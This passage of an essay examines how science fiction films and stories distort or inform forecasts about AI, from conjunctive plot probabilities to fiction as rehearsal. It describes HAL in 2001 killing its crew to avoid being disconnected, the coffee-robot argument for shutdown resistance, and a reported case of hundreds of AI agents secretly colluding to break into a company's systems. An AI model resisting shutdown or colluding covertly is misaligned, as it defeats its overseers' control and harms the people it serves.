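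Researchers could separate these influences by randomly assigning people to watch *Her*, *The Terminator* or an unrelated film, then asking when AI will reach several precisely defined levels of ability. Some participants should also use a chatbot before answering, since the first prediction depends on a real machine reminding them of a character. Hou and colleagues used a similar random assignment, but with articles about AI rather than fiction. Even a well-run experiment would measure only the effect of one more film on people who had been hearing about robots since childhood.

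### Fictional evidence

Anyone making a forecast can avoid using films as evidence, however films affect the public's estimates. In 2007 Yudkowsky called the mistake of treating a story as though it had happened "generalization from fictional evidence." Someone who argues that AI will turn on us because Skynet did is relying on events that a writer made up to hold an audience.

People who know that a film is fiction can still be misled by it. They may take the film as their starting point and adjust from there, asking whether real robots will be as violent or come as soon. They then give little attention to possibilities that no film has covered. The students in Budapest did something like this when they took film plots and made them milder.

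Detail makes the problem worse because it makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true. A plot might have AGI arrive within ten years, inhabit human-looking robots, come to hate people, attack them and lose to a small band of rebels. If each of these five steps had a 50 per cent chance given the ones before it, the whole plot would have a chance of about 3 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for AGI arriving within ten years.

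For the same reason, dismissing the film is a poor argument against AGI. People who call the plot ridiculous are right, but most of its improbability comes from the robots, the hatred and the rebels, so they would be mistaken to conclude that the first step is improbable too. The two errors produce opposite forecasts, but both come from judging claims together because they appear in the same story.

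*Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future* argues that predictions about the distant future are hard to check, so the ones that make good stories become popular whether or not they are accurate. It compares the film *Contagion* (2011), in which a virus kills a quarter or more of the people it infects, often within two days, with the far less deadly COVID-19 pandemic. A film that followed the real events would probably have sold fewer tickets.

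The essay proposes being a little more sceptical of a prediction if it sounds like the plot of a successful book or film, would make the times interesting, and is supposed to come true within three or four decades. This is a reasonable prompt to look for evidence, but a poor way to estimate dates. Every forecast of AGI before the 2060s meets the third criterion, so applying the test mechanically would move estimates later regardless of the evidence. The test would also have counted against a 2020 prediction that hundreds of AI agents would secretly work together to break into a company's computers, which happened six years later.

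Knowing that an idea comes from science fiction tells us very little about how soon engineers will build it, so attempts to correct for fiction can themselves go wrong. The Royal Society's 2018 report, which drew on workshops with more than 150 experts, said that stories about AI concentrated on matters that were either a small part of research or "decades if not centuries away" from reality. It warned that unrealistic hopes would lead to disappointment, and that fear of humanoid robots would distract people from problems such as biased decisions and loss of privacy. Those concerns were sensible. But fluent conversation with a machine, one of the most familiar parts of those stories, was available to the public within about four years.

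### Fiction as rehearsal

Fiction is more useful for working out what might happen than for estimating when. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) argues that stories let the public reason about possible futures. Readers can examine fears and dismiss unfounded ones, and they may find that a fear that sounded too far-fetched for serious discussion is more credible than it seemed. The death rate in *Contagion* was wrong, but a viewer in 2011 who asked how their city would handle a quarantine was asking a good question.

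When HAL learns that the astronauts mean to disconnect it, it kills most of the crew and tells the survivor that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise. Even viewers who haven't read Omohundro or Bostrom can see from this why a machine with a goal might resist being switched off, a problem that researchers now study. But HAL also says it is afraid, and viewers who think it resists out of fear may conclude that a machine without feelings would be safe. To learn from the film, viewers have to ask which parts of the plot would still happen if HAL felt nothing. The example of the coffee robot that disables its off switch suggests that HAL would still resist being disconnected.

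Frightening stories can also be useful. Some participants in the Royal Society's workshops thought that fears about nuclear power had helped make safety part of the industry's culture. The comparison is imperfect because nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities, so those fears did not depend on fiction. Participants also heard that early excitement had led to promises of electricity "too cheap to meter", which critics were still quoting decades later.

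Fiction works best as a rehearsal for the future when it covers a range of outcomes, but the Budapest students had mostly used it to rehearse disasters. One student wanted more positive utopias, so that people could choose a future and develop technology for it instead of constantly adapting to technology. Vicsek and Pinter recommend backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it would like and works backwards through the steps needed to reach it. They also mention contests for stories about a plausible good world in 2045. Such stories may influence AI models as well as readers, since developers have begun training models on fiction about AIs that behave well.
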